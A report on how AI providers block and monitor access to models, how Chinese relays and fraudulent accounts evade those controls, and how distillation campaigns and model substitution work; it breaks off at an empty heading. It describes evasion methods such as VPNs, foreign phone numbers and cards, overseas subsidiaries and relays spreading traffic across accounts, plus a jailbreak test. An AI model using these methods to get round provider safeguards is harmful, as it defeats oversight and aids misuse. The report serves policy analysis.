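# The limits of access blocking and account monitoring as AI governance tools

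## What access controls on AI models are for

Access controls on AI models are the rules and checks that AI companies and governments use to try to keep certain people, firms and countries from using advanced AI systems. Two of the most common are access blocking, which means refusing service because of a customer's location, ownership or identity, and account monitoring, which means examining how accounts are used and closing those that break the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make ChatGPT and Claude, do both.

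Access blocking and account monitoring both act on the account, and the account holder may not be the person using it. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes resellers in Beijing who forward their customers' requests to Claude and ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad. An unauthorised reseller of this kind is called a relay. Relays do good business, but the controls may still be useful, depending largely on what they were meant to achieve and whether a control somewhere else would have worked better.

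### From chip to answer

Training and running a large model takes compute, the processing power of specialised chips that companies install by the thousand in data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that most AI development happens on rented chips that developers reach over a network. During training, the chips process a vast amount of data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model without its maker's help or permission.

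A provider is a company that runs an AI model and sells access to it. Two providers, OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their strongest models private. Customers open accounts and send requests through a chat window or an API (application programming interface), which lets software send requests to a model and receive answers. The provider returns the answer to the account, and the account holder may pass it on to someone else. An intermediary is any party between the provider and the end user. Many are lawful, such as a cloud platform that offers several companies' models or an app that has one built in. The end user is the person or firm that writes the request and uses the answer, whether or not they hold the account.

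Developers can also train one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model, a process called distillation. Providers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. A competitor that collects enough answers can distil a provider's model without access to its weights.

A company or government can step in at any point along this chain:

| Link | What a control can do there | Who can apply it |
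|---|---|---|
| Chip | Require a licence for sale or export | Government |
| Data centre | Require a licence, or a check on who rents the chips | Government, cloud company |
| Training run | Require reports on very large runs, or limit them | Government, cloud company |
| Weights | Guard them against theft, restrict their transfer | Developer, government |
| Hosted model | Hold the model back, or release it only to some customers | Provider, government |
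| Account | Check location, ownership and identity; refuse or close | Provider, cloud platform |
| Answer | Refuse dangerous requests, keep logs, look for signs of copying | Provider |

Controls are easier to enforce at some links than at others. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are an unusually good place to intervene because they are physical objects that can be counted and withheld, and because very few companies can make them. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share. Running a single copy of a model also takes far less compute than training it, so small deployments are hard to find. However, a chip control affects everything the buyer might have done with the chip, harmless or not. A provider that looks at accounts and the model's answers can tell one customer from another, but only as far as the customers' details are true.

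Existing rules tend to focus on training. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) instead rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting the use of models. Commercial providers already run the technology behind fifteen of them, but these are ready only where the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs a model itself. Use is also harder to check than training, because customers who want to train a model are a few large, identifiable firms with long jobs, whereas API requests are small, extremely numerous and often written by software.

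### Four purposes

Companies and officials give several reasons for controlling access to AI models, often in the same document, and a tool that serves one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another.

The broadest aim is to deny a country's firms and institutions the everyday use of a good model. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues for something close to this on security grounds. Authoritarian governments can compel companies under their control to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, so applications built with Claude might end up serving the military. A control with this aim has to keep out a very large number of people, each of whom wants only a little access. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) lists professors, students, developers and hobbyists among the customers of China's grey market in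 American models. Keeping them out matters only if their ordinary work adds up to some strategic advantage.

Denying help to a rival developer is a narrower aim, and the main worry is distillation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of American models they distil, just as AI may be about to speed up AI research. American companies also have money at stake. The online journal Just Security separates this commercial interest from the strategic one, and rests the case for government action above all on keeping the copied capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. Distillation requires answers in bulk, which makes a rival developer easier to notice than someone asking a single question. A control that only reduces the volume may therefore do some good.

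Reducing the volume of use does little to prevent dangerous misuse, such as getting help with a cyberattack or a pathogen. A handful of answers might be enough, and Sastry and colleagues point out that anyone who had designed a pathogen with a model could share the design widely. A customer's country is also a weak guide to intent. It matters more whether the provider can recognise a dangerous request and whether the same help is available from another model.

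Another purpose of access controls is to establish afterwards who did what, which an identity check can help do even if it turns nobody away. Logs tied to a real identity let a provider close the right account, warn other companies or give investigators a name. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes this argument for large-scale rented compute. To make access "traceable, auditable, and revocable", it proposes "know your customer" (KYC) checks, which banks must carry out to establish who a customer is before serving them.

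Access controls can achieve one of these aims while failing at another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, drew over 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Access blocking failed, because Anthropic did not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, and the laboratories still used it on a large scale. But Anthropic says it traced each campaign to a particular laboratory with high confidence, in DeepSeek's case down to individual researchers, and caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. These attributions are Anthropic's own, and a company in a dispute with its competitors has some reason to sound certain. If they are right, account monitoring identified who was responsible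 even though access blocking did not keep a rival from getting help.

### Company rules and export law

Most access blocking is based on contracts. Each provider sets its terms of service, decides who may have an account, and enforces this by refusing or closing accounts, so the rules can differ between companies. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused any firm more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, such as China, wherever the firm operates. OpenAI restricts access in China and Hong Kong but, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, permits some Chinese-owned companies to use its services in places where it can enforce protections. In June 2026, OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba over suspected distillation.

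Someone who breaks a provider's terms usually risks little more than losing their account. IIPLA, an intellectual-property association, notes that ordinary breaches do not typically create liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Using a false identity or getting around access controls could create liability.

Export controls are law, and in the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces them. BIS's *Penalties* lists up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $1 million per violation, as well as administrative penalties of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also deny a violator its export privileges, which bars other businesses from dealing with it in any export that the regulations cover. In 2025 BIS imposed about $324 million in penalties, including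 $95 million on Cadence Design Systems for exporting chip-design software and hardware to blacklisted buyers.

Export law applies most clearly to chips. Since November 2026 it has also covered data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Its application to hosted models is much less certain. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers whether it could apply to a model's weights, its answers or its use from abroad. Weights are the clearest case, and the Biden administration briefly put them on the control list before the Trump administration rescinded the rule. But API customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would not affect ordinary users. Dangerous answers might count as controlled "technology" if they contained information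 necessary to develop or use a controlled item. It is far from clear that using a model from abroad is an export at all. Export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to change that.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein calls this the first enforcement of export controls on access to an AI model. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government was concerned about misuse because researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*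 reports Anthropic's reply that other models already on the market could do what the researchers had demonstrated. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. If they were right, the order denied attackers very little. The department withdrew it 18 days later, on June 30 (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

Ten days before that order, the White House issued an executive order on AI that expressly creates no mandatory licensing, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. But by October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing the administration's unpublished framework for AI models as a de facto licensing system. The line between company rules and law is therefore still changing for hosted models.

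### Prevention, cost, delay and visibility

The June order is one of the few controls that probably prevented distillation outright for a time, and Uren notes that it did so by preventing everyone from using the models. A control that doesn't prevent distillation may still raise the cost of access, delay it, or make the use visible to someone who can act on it. These four effects (prevention, cost, delay and visibility) are a workable way to judge a control, provided one compares them with what would have happened without it and counts the burden it places on everyone else.

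In a hypothetical case, a provider bans a robotics firm because of who owns it. The firm, which had expected to pay $100,000 a month for the model, spends ten weeks finding an intermediary that will supply it. It then pays $130,000 a month and loses service for a day or two whenever the provider closes an account. The provider releases a better model every 26 weeks.

The firm evaded the ban, so the ban prevented nothing. It did raise the firm's costs by 30%, or $360,000 a year, and delayed its access by ten weeks, well over a third of the time that the model was the provider's best. The ban also reduced the provider's visibility. Without it, the provider would have known the firm by name, but now it sees only somebody else's account.

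The ban could be evaded, but whether it was worthwhile depends on its aim. If the aim was to deny everyday use, it achieved little, since the engineers have their model and the firm can probably afford the price. If the aim was to slow a firm building a rival model, the ten-week delay could matter quite a lot, though it may not recur because the intermediary will already be in place when the next model comes out. If the aim was to prevent dangerous misuse, the ban delayed access by ten weeks but then left investigators worse off than before.

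*Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) cites reports that Chinese companies including Ant Group and ByteDance kept using Claude despite the ban, through overseas entities and cloud services. Uren reports that customers in China's grey market pay as much as 70 to 90 percent below official prices, so evading the restrictions appears to save them money. But some relays secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer ordered, and some sell customers' requests and the answers to Chinese model makers. Those sales might matter much more to a company with trade secrets than to a student.

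The sale of those records makes it harder to deny everyday use and hinder rival developers at the same time. People who cannot buy from the provider go to relays, and the relays' logs become material for distillation. Blocking everyday users may therefore help rival developers slightly.

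## How providers check location, ownership and identity

A provider usually knows its customers only through a sign-up form and a network connection. It can check the connection's IP address, the card and phone number attached to the account, the owners of a corporate customer and, increasingly, a passport held up to a camera. Each check measures something slightly different from what the provider wants to know, so the provider accepts some people it meant to refuse and turns away some lawful customers.

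### Network addresses

Every request to a model arrives with an IP address, the number the provider's servers use to send back the answer. The provider looks up the address in a database that matches blocks of addresses to countries, and refuses requests from countries it does not serve. OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries and territories for its API, and warns that it may block or suspend accounts that use the API elsewhere or offer it to others there. For some time, OpenAI did not strictly enforce this policy. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reportedly Moving to Block Chinese Access to AI Tools* describes the change in June 2024, when OpenAI told developers in China that it would start blocking their traffic, and Chinese companies began urging those developers to switch to the companies' own products.

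Google has a similar list of countries for its Gemini API and for AI Studio, its website for trying out Gemini models. But it suggests that people elsewhere try the API on its business cloud platform instead, so residents of an unlisted country may still have a lawful way to use Gemini.

An IP address locates the machine that sent a request, which may be far from the user. For Colab, its service for running code on remote machines, Google says it goes by the machine's region, not the user's. Someone in Shanghai who connects through a virtual private network (VPN) server in Tokyo appears to be in Tokyo. An address also doesn't show nationality, so an American on a business trip to Shanghai appears to be Chinese. The databases that match addresses to locations can also be wrong. In a forum post, *Gemini API Access Issue*, a developer complained that Google had refused access to a server for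 being in an unsupported location, although several lookup tools placed it in San Jose, California. A single complaint doesn't show how common such errors are.

### Payment cards and phone numbers

A payment card shows which country's bank issued it. A phone number carries a country code, and the provider can send a message to confirm that the applicant controls it. OpenAI does this by text or, in twelve countries including India and Nigeria, through WhatsApp, according to its *Which countries do you support for WhatsApp phone verification?*

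A provider infers where a customer lives from these details, but people keep their cards and phone numbers when they move. A Chinese student in London may arouse suspicion by paying with a card from home, while an engineer who has returned to Shanghai after years in California may go unnoticed with an American card and number. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* (2026) reports that people in China can generally use ChatGPT with a VPN, a foreign phone number and an international payment method.

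Claude accounts are harder to keep. Users in China often report that Anthropic suspended their accounts without warning even though they had taken the same precautions, and an Anthropic spokesman told WIRED that the company uses a range of evolving detection systems. Weak evidence can be more useful in combination. An account with a Japanese address, a Hong Kong card and a British phone number might well justify a closer look, although many expatriates also fit that description.

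### Corporate ownership

A company can be registered in one country, staffed in another and owned from a third. Anthropic's 50% rule of September 2025 therefore looks at ownership, counting shares held "directly or indirectly". Anthropic also bars any other organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from an unsupported region. It feared that governments would compel such firms to help them, and that subsidiaries would distil Claude and use it to compete with American and allied companies. A lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* called the policy the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company.

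Ownership is much harder to observe than an address. A registration number can confirm that a firm exists and where, but the shareholders on record may be companies with shareholders of their own. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a firm in Dublin. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 36% of the Dublin firm, below the 50% threshold. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the Dublin firm, so the firm would be over the threshold if ownership were traced through majority stakes. Anthropic's announcement does not specify how to calculate the 50%, though its broader wording about control seems to cover the Dublin firm. Anthropic also did not explain how it would find out who owns a company.

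The rule can miss a firm with complicated or hidden ownership. It can also catch a European company whose Chinese parent is a passive investor and never sees the company's data.

Ownership rules have proved difficult to enforce even when the ownership is simple. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, which summarises a Financial Times report of July 2026, the Chinese financial group Ant gave employees corporate Claude accounts, which they reached through an intranet connected to its Singapore entity. The rule already covered a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore, so the weakness was in enforcement. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports that Anthropic has since expanded its detection and closed accounts.

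A Singapore address is especially uninformative about who owns a company. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Google DeepMind have opened laboratories there while Chinese firms such as Tencent have deepened their investment.

OpenAI and Google do not apply Anthropic's ownership test. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* reports that both confirmed supplying Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The three parent companies are on the Pentagon's list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. The sales are legal. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it does not think "nationality alone should decide access". Google pointed to its ban on distillation.

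Having Chinese firms sign up under their own names has some value, as OpenAI's suspension of Alibaba-linked users suggests. But OpenAI has to notice misuse before it can suspend a customer, and by then the customer may already have what it wanted. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argues that Chinese firms should not have access to the most advanced models, wherever they log in from.

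### Identity documents

OpenAI began asking organisations for identity documents in return for access to its more advanced models in April 2025, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Anthropic followed a year later. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, anyone selected for a check must have a physical, government-issued photo ID with them and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, screenshots or digital IDs. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic uses these checks for certain capabilities and as part of what it calls routine integrity checks, so many users are never checked.

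OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a similar procedure, but the ID must come from a country or territory that OpenAI supports, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. OpenAI may also compare a business's details with official registration or tax records. Google's published conditions for ordinary Gemini API users are lighter. Users must be in a supported region and at least 18 years old, and some have to prove their age.

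The document and selfie show that a person with a particular name and face took part in the check. A passport also shows nationality, while a driving licence shows roughly where someone lived when they got it. OpenAI also accepts residence permits, so a Chinese citizen settled in Germany may be able to pass with a German permit. None of these documents shows where the person is today.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic made the difference between residence and nationality important because it covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff (Fortune, 2026). Driving licences would not have identified these people, since non-citizens hold American ones too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need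 controls on users' nationality.

Identity checks are more clearly useful against accounts created in bulk. The Next Web reports that Anthropic told Congress it believed Alibaba had used around 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account. If every account had required a different person with a physical document, the campaign would have needed 25,000 willing people. It might have used fewer accounts more heavily, but heavy use is easier to notice. Identity checks help less if one verified organisation can generate as much traffic as thousands of individuals.

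### The account holder and the author

The provider receives a network address with every request, but its other evidence of a customer's location, ownership and identity is only as recent as the day someone supplied it. After that, the customer's software identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters that works much like a password. The provider treats whoever has the key as the customer, so it may know who opened the account without knowing who wrote a particular request.

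For most businesses, it is normal for one verified account to serve many people whom the provider has not identified. A hospital might have one account for 500 doctors, verified with a single administrator's passport. A homework app might forward questions from a million pupils who have never heard of the provider. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), an analyst noted soon after OpenAI's new check began that it verified the organisation and not the individual user.

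Relays also rely on the fact that the person who holds an account may not be the person who writes the prompts. Better document checks do not solve this, because someone can pass them with a genuine passport and then let others use the account. A provider could require business customers to identify their own users, but then every app that uses its models would have to check passports. Alternatively, the provider can look for signs of sharing in account activity.

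### Costs to lawful users

Location rules exclude many people whom providers aren't worried about. WIRED spoke to academics and engineers in China who preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Anthropic justifies its ownership rule by citing companies that a government can compel to cooperate, but its regional ban also applies to a student in Beijing or a visiting researcher.

People who have left an unsupported country may also have trouble. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a developer asked OpenAI whether a Russian passport would disqualify its holder wherever they lived. OpenAI's current rules suggest that a residence permit from a supported country could be enough, which helps settled emigrants more than recent arrivals or people whose papers have lapsed.

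Other users fail for reasons unrelated to their country. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, an independent developer described completing the ID and selfie steps, then seeing the status "Identity rejected" with no way to retry. *Requesting Staff Assistance* concerns a user whose verification locked because of a mismatch in the document's language. OpenAI now offers retries or appeals in some cases, but its staff cannot override or explain a result. People who fail keep the access they already had. Anthropic allows several attempts and will review a case after that.

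Forum complaints cannot show how often these checks go wrong, but even a low error rate would affect many people at a large provider. If a provider checked five million lawful users and wrongly refused one in 200, it would shut out 25,000 of them, which is also the number of fake accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba.

Users who pass the identity check have given a company images of their passport and face. Anthropic's contractor, Persona Identities, stores the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train models on them or to share them beyond its fraud-prevention partners, except where the law requires it. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* adds that Persona collects templates of facial geometry, which count as biometric data. A leak would be serious because people can't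 replace their face as they would a stolen password.

Verification also ends anonymous use for the people it covers. Once a provider can connect an account to a legal name, a court may be able to as well. People may therefore decide not to ask about an illness, a violent partner or an employer's misconduct.

Some checks can be more private. For age checks, Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* describes how another contractor, Yoti, examines a face or document, deletes the images and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed. A similar check could perhaps confirm that someone lives in a supported country without revealing their name. But it would be much less useful for tracing a culprit afterwards, because nobody would have kept the name.

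Providers justify intrusive identity checks mainly by the access they make possible. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that extra identification is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", but argues that, together with other safeguards, it lets the company give riskier capabilities to more people who defend computer systems. On this view, these users would often get no access without an identity check. The June shutdown, which cut off Americans as well as foreigners, gives this argument some support.

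There are also signs that providers' wider campaign against distillation is working. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that increasingly effective safeguards had helped delay the next flagship model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Those safeguards go well beyond checking passports and selfies, so it is hard to know how much identity checks contributed to the delay.

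### Vetted users

Identity checks are most convincing when they admit a small group to something dangerous. Cybersecurity is the main example, because a model that finds a flaw in software can help someone repair it or attack it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all now give approved security workers more than they give ordinary customers:

| | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI: Daybreak | Google: Fairwind Program |
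|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations; individuals for the lowest of three tiers | Organisations and individuals | Governments and other organisations |
| What the company looks at | Identity or business records and security measures; for higher tiers, evidence of expertise | Identity, intended use and risk; individuals need a physical security key | The organisation's security history and ethical record |
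| Limits on users | 75 people in the middle tier, 25 in the top one | Individuals must be adults; not available in every region | Internal security teams only |

These programmes require more than a passport check. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires organisations in its two upper tiers to run background checks and use devices that they control. Applicants for the middle tier, which covers authorised break-in tests, must also show evidence such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the top tier, which covers systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* requires its partners to track which employees use the model and forbids them from sharing or reselling access. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Google vice president Flynn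 (2026) reports that Google launched the programme in September 2026 with more than 650 partners. Flynn argues that early access gives defenders time to strengthen their systems before attackers get similar capabilities.

Vetting of this kind makes it more likely that the account holder is the person writing the requests. In its upper tiers, Anthropic admits only people on the team named in the application, and if an organisation goes over its limit, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back under. An approved firm needs separate permission to use the programme for clients, and Anthropic does not yet accept any product that lets customers write their own requests to the model. OpenAI requires individual members to sign in with a hardware key whose credentials nobody can copy to another device. A member could still lend out the key, but could not sell the same login to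 hundreds of people at once.

Network addresses are a more useful check when a provider accepts only approved ones. OpenAI says an organisation must connect from an address on an approved list to use its GPT-6 Cyber model through the API. An outsider can evade a ban on Chinese addresses by using almost any address outside China, but would need one of the few approved addresses to get past this check.

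Vetted users also have more to lose. A security firm caught passing on its access could lose clients, professional standing and the tool its staff rely on, whereas a person with a throwaway account loses very little. This is a good reason to expect fewer abuses, but it doesn't show how many occur, and a vetted user's discreet misuse might be difficult to spot. The checks can also fail. OpenAI removed some individual members and asked them to verify again after finding a fault in its process.

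Anthropic could partly restore access during the June shutdown because a group of its users was known. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on June 26, four days before the government lifted the controls altogether. But careful vetting takes time, and although Anthropic aims to decide on middle-tier applications within two weeks, it currently takes longer because of high demand. OpenAI already had some 800 million users in April 2025, according to Biometric Update, and no company could vet that many people in the same way.

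## How resellers separate the user from the account

Outside these small vetted programmes, a provider has little control over who uses an approved account, and relays exploit this.

### The path of a request

Suppose a developer in Shanghai wants Claude to find a bug in her code. She pays a relay in yuan, and the relay issues her a key. Her software sends the request over an encrypted connection to the relay's server, which may be in Tokyo or Los Angeles. The relay decrypts the request there, chooses one of its own accounts, and uses that account's key to send the request to Anthropic over a second encrypted connection. Anthropic returns the answer to the relay, which passes it to her.

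Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the Middleman Delivers* that a relay that forwards requests can also change the customer's instructions, send them to a different model, edit the answer or misreport how much text the model processed. If several intermediaries handle the same request, a customer who notices a fault may be unable to tell which one caused it.

Each party sees a different part of the exchange:

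| | Customer | Relay | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's network address | Yes | Yes | No |
| Customer's payment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Name and documents behind the account | No | Usually | Yes, if it checked them |
| Request as the customer wrote it | Yes | Yes | Only if the relay left it unchanged |
| Model that answered | Only the name the relay reports | Usually | Yes, if the request reached it |
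| Answer as the model gave it | Only if the relay left it unchanged | Yes | Yes, if the request reached it |

The provider's checks can all work perfectly and still identify someone other than the customer. The network address belongs to the relay's server, the payment card and any passport came with the account, and the customer's payment in yuan never reaches the provider.

Relays may also distort what providers know about their markets. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian notes that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026, and hints that users in China were part of the reason. Singapore is also rich and has many technology companies, so the figure is only weak evidence of use from China.

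Sometimes the account holder doesn't know that their access is being resold. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes criminals who make money from other people's access to cloud-hosted models and leave the victims with six-figure bills. The provider then has a real customer on record who did nothing wrong.

End users may also not know which company's model they are using. The journalist Гордеев (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their users' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as their own models' work. If the accusation is true, some people used Claude without knowing it, and Anthropic did not know who they were.

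The provider still sees the text of requests, which may contain clues such as comments in Chinese. But a Chinese engineer in Toronto would leave the same clues, and a relay mixes many people's work together. *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in the American nonprofit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, warns that these services spread traffic over different accounts and cloud platforms, which can make malicious activity difficult to detect.

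### How many relays there are

Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* that Team Cymru, a company that tracks internet threats, confirmed 10,867 relays serving users in China from eight days of scanning data. The total later passed 80,000. The first 10,867 were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. If the largest host had removed all of its confirmed relays, it would have removed only about 1,200.

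These figures are for servers, and nobody knows how many customers each one has. All but 58 of the first batch ran one of two related programs, which suggests that Team Cymru recognised relays by their software. If so, it could have missed relays that run other software and included a few private servers, since forwarding software has honest uses. The programmer Willison (2026) describes two other programs popular with resellers as legitimate products for spreading requests across several keys. The jump to 80,000 may be due more to further scanning than to market growth.

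Team Cymru also examined the traffic of one cluster hosted in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 of its relays, uploading about 14 terabytes and downloading more than seven. That is about 13 addresses per relay, and possibly more users, since many people in an office can share one address.

Seventeen relays sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. Team Cymru considered the volume consistent with large-scale automated querying, but could not confirm distillation because it could not read the prompts or answers. The ratio is weak evidence of distillation. Ordinary programming also involves far more uploading than downloading, because coding tools often resend the whole conversation and the relevant files each time they request the next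 step from a model. Someone collecting training data would generally want long answers, which would lower the ratio.

The 81 gigabytes were also less than 1% of what the Chinese and Hong Kong addresses had uploaded to the cluster. The rest may have gone to other providers, to cloud platforms or through further servers. Even researchers who could watch the network saw little of the route between customers and models. Team Cymru has given the relays' addresses to the affected providers, who can block them until the operators move to new ones.

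Other evidence suggests a sizeable and fairly open trade. The Korean columnist 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, citing the news site The Information, adds that the Beijing building with six resellers has only about 30 tenants. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 relays and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, and that payments from wallets with suspected links to China rose in the days after American companies released new models. Chainalysis sells cryptocurrency tracing, so it has an interest in the subject, and it concedes that its data cannot confirm why payments rose. But the pattern would fit customers who want the newest model, either to use or to copy.

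### What access costs

Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, reports that relays sell access to Claude for as little as 10% of the official price. She writes that a typical rate is one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, the units of text by which providers bill usage. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is a discount of roughly 86%.

Qian's essay draws on informal conversations, public discussions and desk research, with no systematic sample of prices. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* repeats her figure of a tenth of the official rate and adds no evidence. The October report in The Information, which 안 summarises, gives the same figure and may be independent. But a tenth could be what the cheapest sellers advertise, and the average customer may well pay more.

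The LessWrong forum post *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?* puts the price of Claude Opus 4.8 from the most reputable relays at $7.50 per million output tokens, compared with $4.20 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. It argues that relays force Chinese developers to keep their prices down. If so, those developers still have to compete with Claude despite Anthropic's ban.

Wu and colleagues found nine relays that charged about the same as the official service and one that charged more.

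Relays can afford such discounts partly through the model swaps and record sales that Uren describes. Qian adds that relays pay less than list price for their own access, sometimes through fraud, and may charge for more tokens than the customer needed. An advertised discount is therefore a poor indication of the real price.

### What customers get

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for relays used in scientific research. They started from papers with public code from two 2024 AI conferences and found 92 projects that used a model through an API, 21 of which sent requests to a relay. They then searched public code for those relays' addresses, and repeated the search with each new relay they found until no more turned up. This gave them 17 relays and 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Fifteen of the relays belonged to individuals who had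 not clearly disclosed their identities, and four had closed by the time they wrote up the results. The method favours relays that academics use, so it reveals less about those that serve companies.

Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested three popular relays with eight models each. They gave the same exam questions to the relay and to the official API and compared the scores. They also tried to identify each model by its "fingerprint", using a program that sends a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. The program was right 96% of the time on models the researchers had set up themselves.

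In 11 of the 24 cases, the fingerprint matched a different model from the one the relay advertised. Two relays that advertised GPT-5 returned answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model that anyone can download. One of them charged the full official price for GPT-5. In four of the 11 cases, though, the matched model was newer or larger than the one advertised. For example, two relays seemed to supply Gemini 2.5 Flash to customers who had ordered Gemini 2.0 Flash, though one charged about seven times the older model's official price.

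The most quoted result concerns Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 84% on medical exam questions through Google's API but only about 37% through each of three relays. Qian and Tom's Hardware both cite this as a sign of widespread model swapping in an audit of 17 relays. But the researchers ran this test on only three relays, and the fingerprint at all three matched the real Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays had cut back the model's reasoning to save money. The three scores are oddly similar, so the relays may have had a common supplier.

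Unreliable relays also affect people who never use them. When Zhang and colleagues attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash with a trick for getting around its safeguards, its answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness through the official API but only about 0.67 through the relays. A safety researcher who had used a relay would have thought the model safer than it was. Most of the researchers behind the 187 papers worked in places such as China, where providers restrict access. Zhang and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, that co-authors in supported countries run the queries through the official API.

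Wu and colleagues tested a newer set of 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They used questions that the real models could answer but cheaper ones tended to get wrong. Seven of the ten low-price relays gave noticeably different results from the official API for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few relays, the gap between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and accuracy. The relays Wu and colleagues chose had English websites and took credit cards or PayPal, so their customers may be quite different from those of relays in Beijing.

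A relay that passed the test may still have been substituting models. In simulations where GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, supplied a quarter of the answers, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time. Some relays also changed between tests. Of 35 combinations of relay and model that the researchers retested 11 to 18 days later, five no longer looked different from the official API and two had begun to look different.

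Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. The official API counted one question as 36 tokens, while three relays counted more than 4,400. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether these relays had added hidden instructions or inflated the count. They could check the account balance at only one of the five, and that relay had charged for the extra tokens. An extra 4,200 tokens would add about 8% to a coding request of 50,000 tokens, but could cancel much of the discount on a short question.

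### Who sees the prompts

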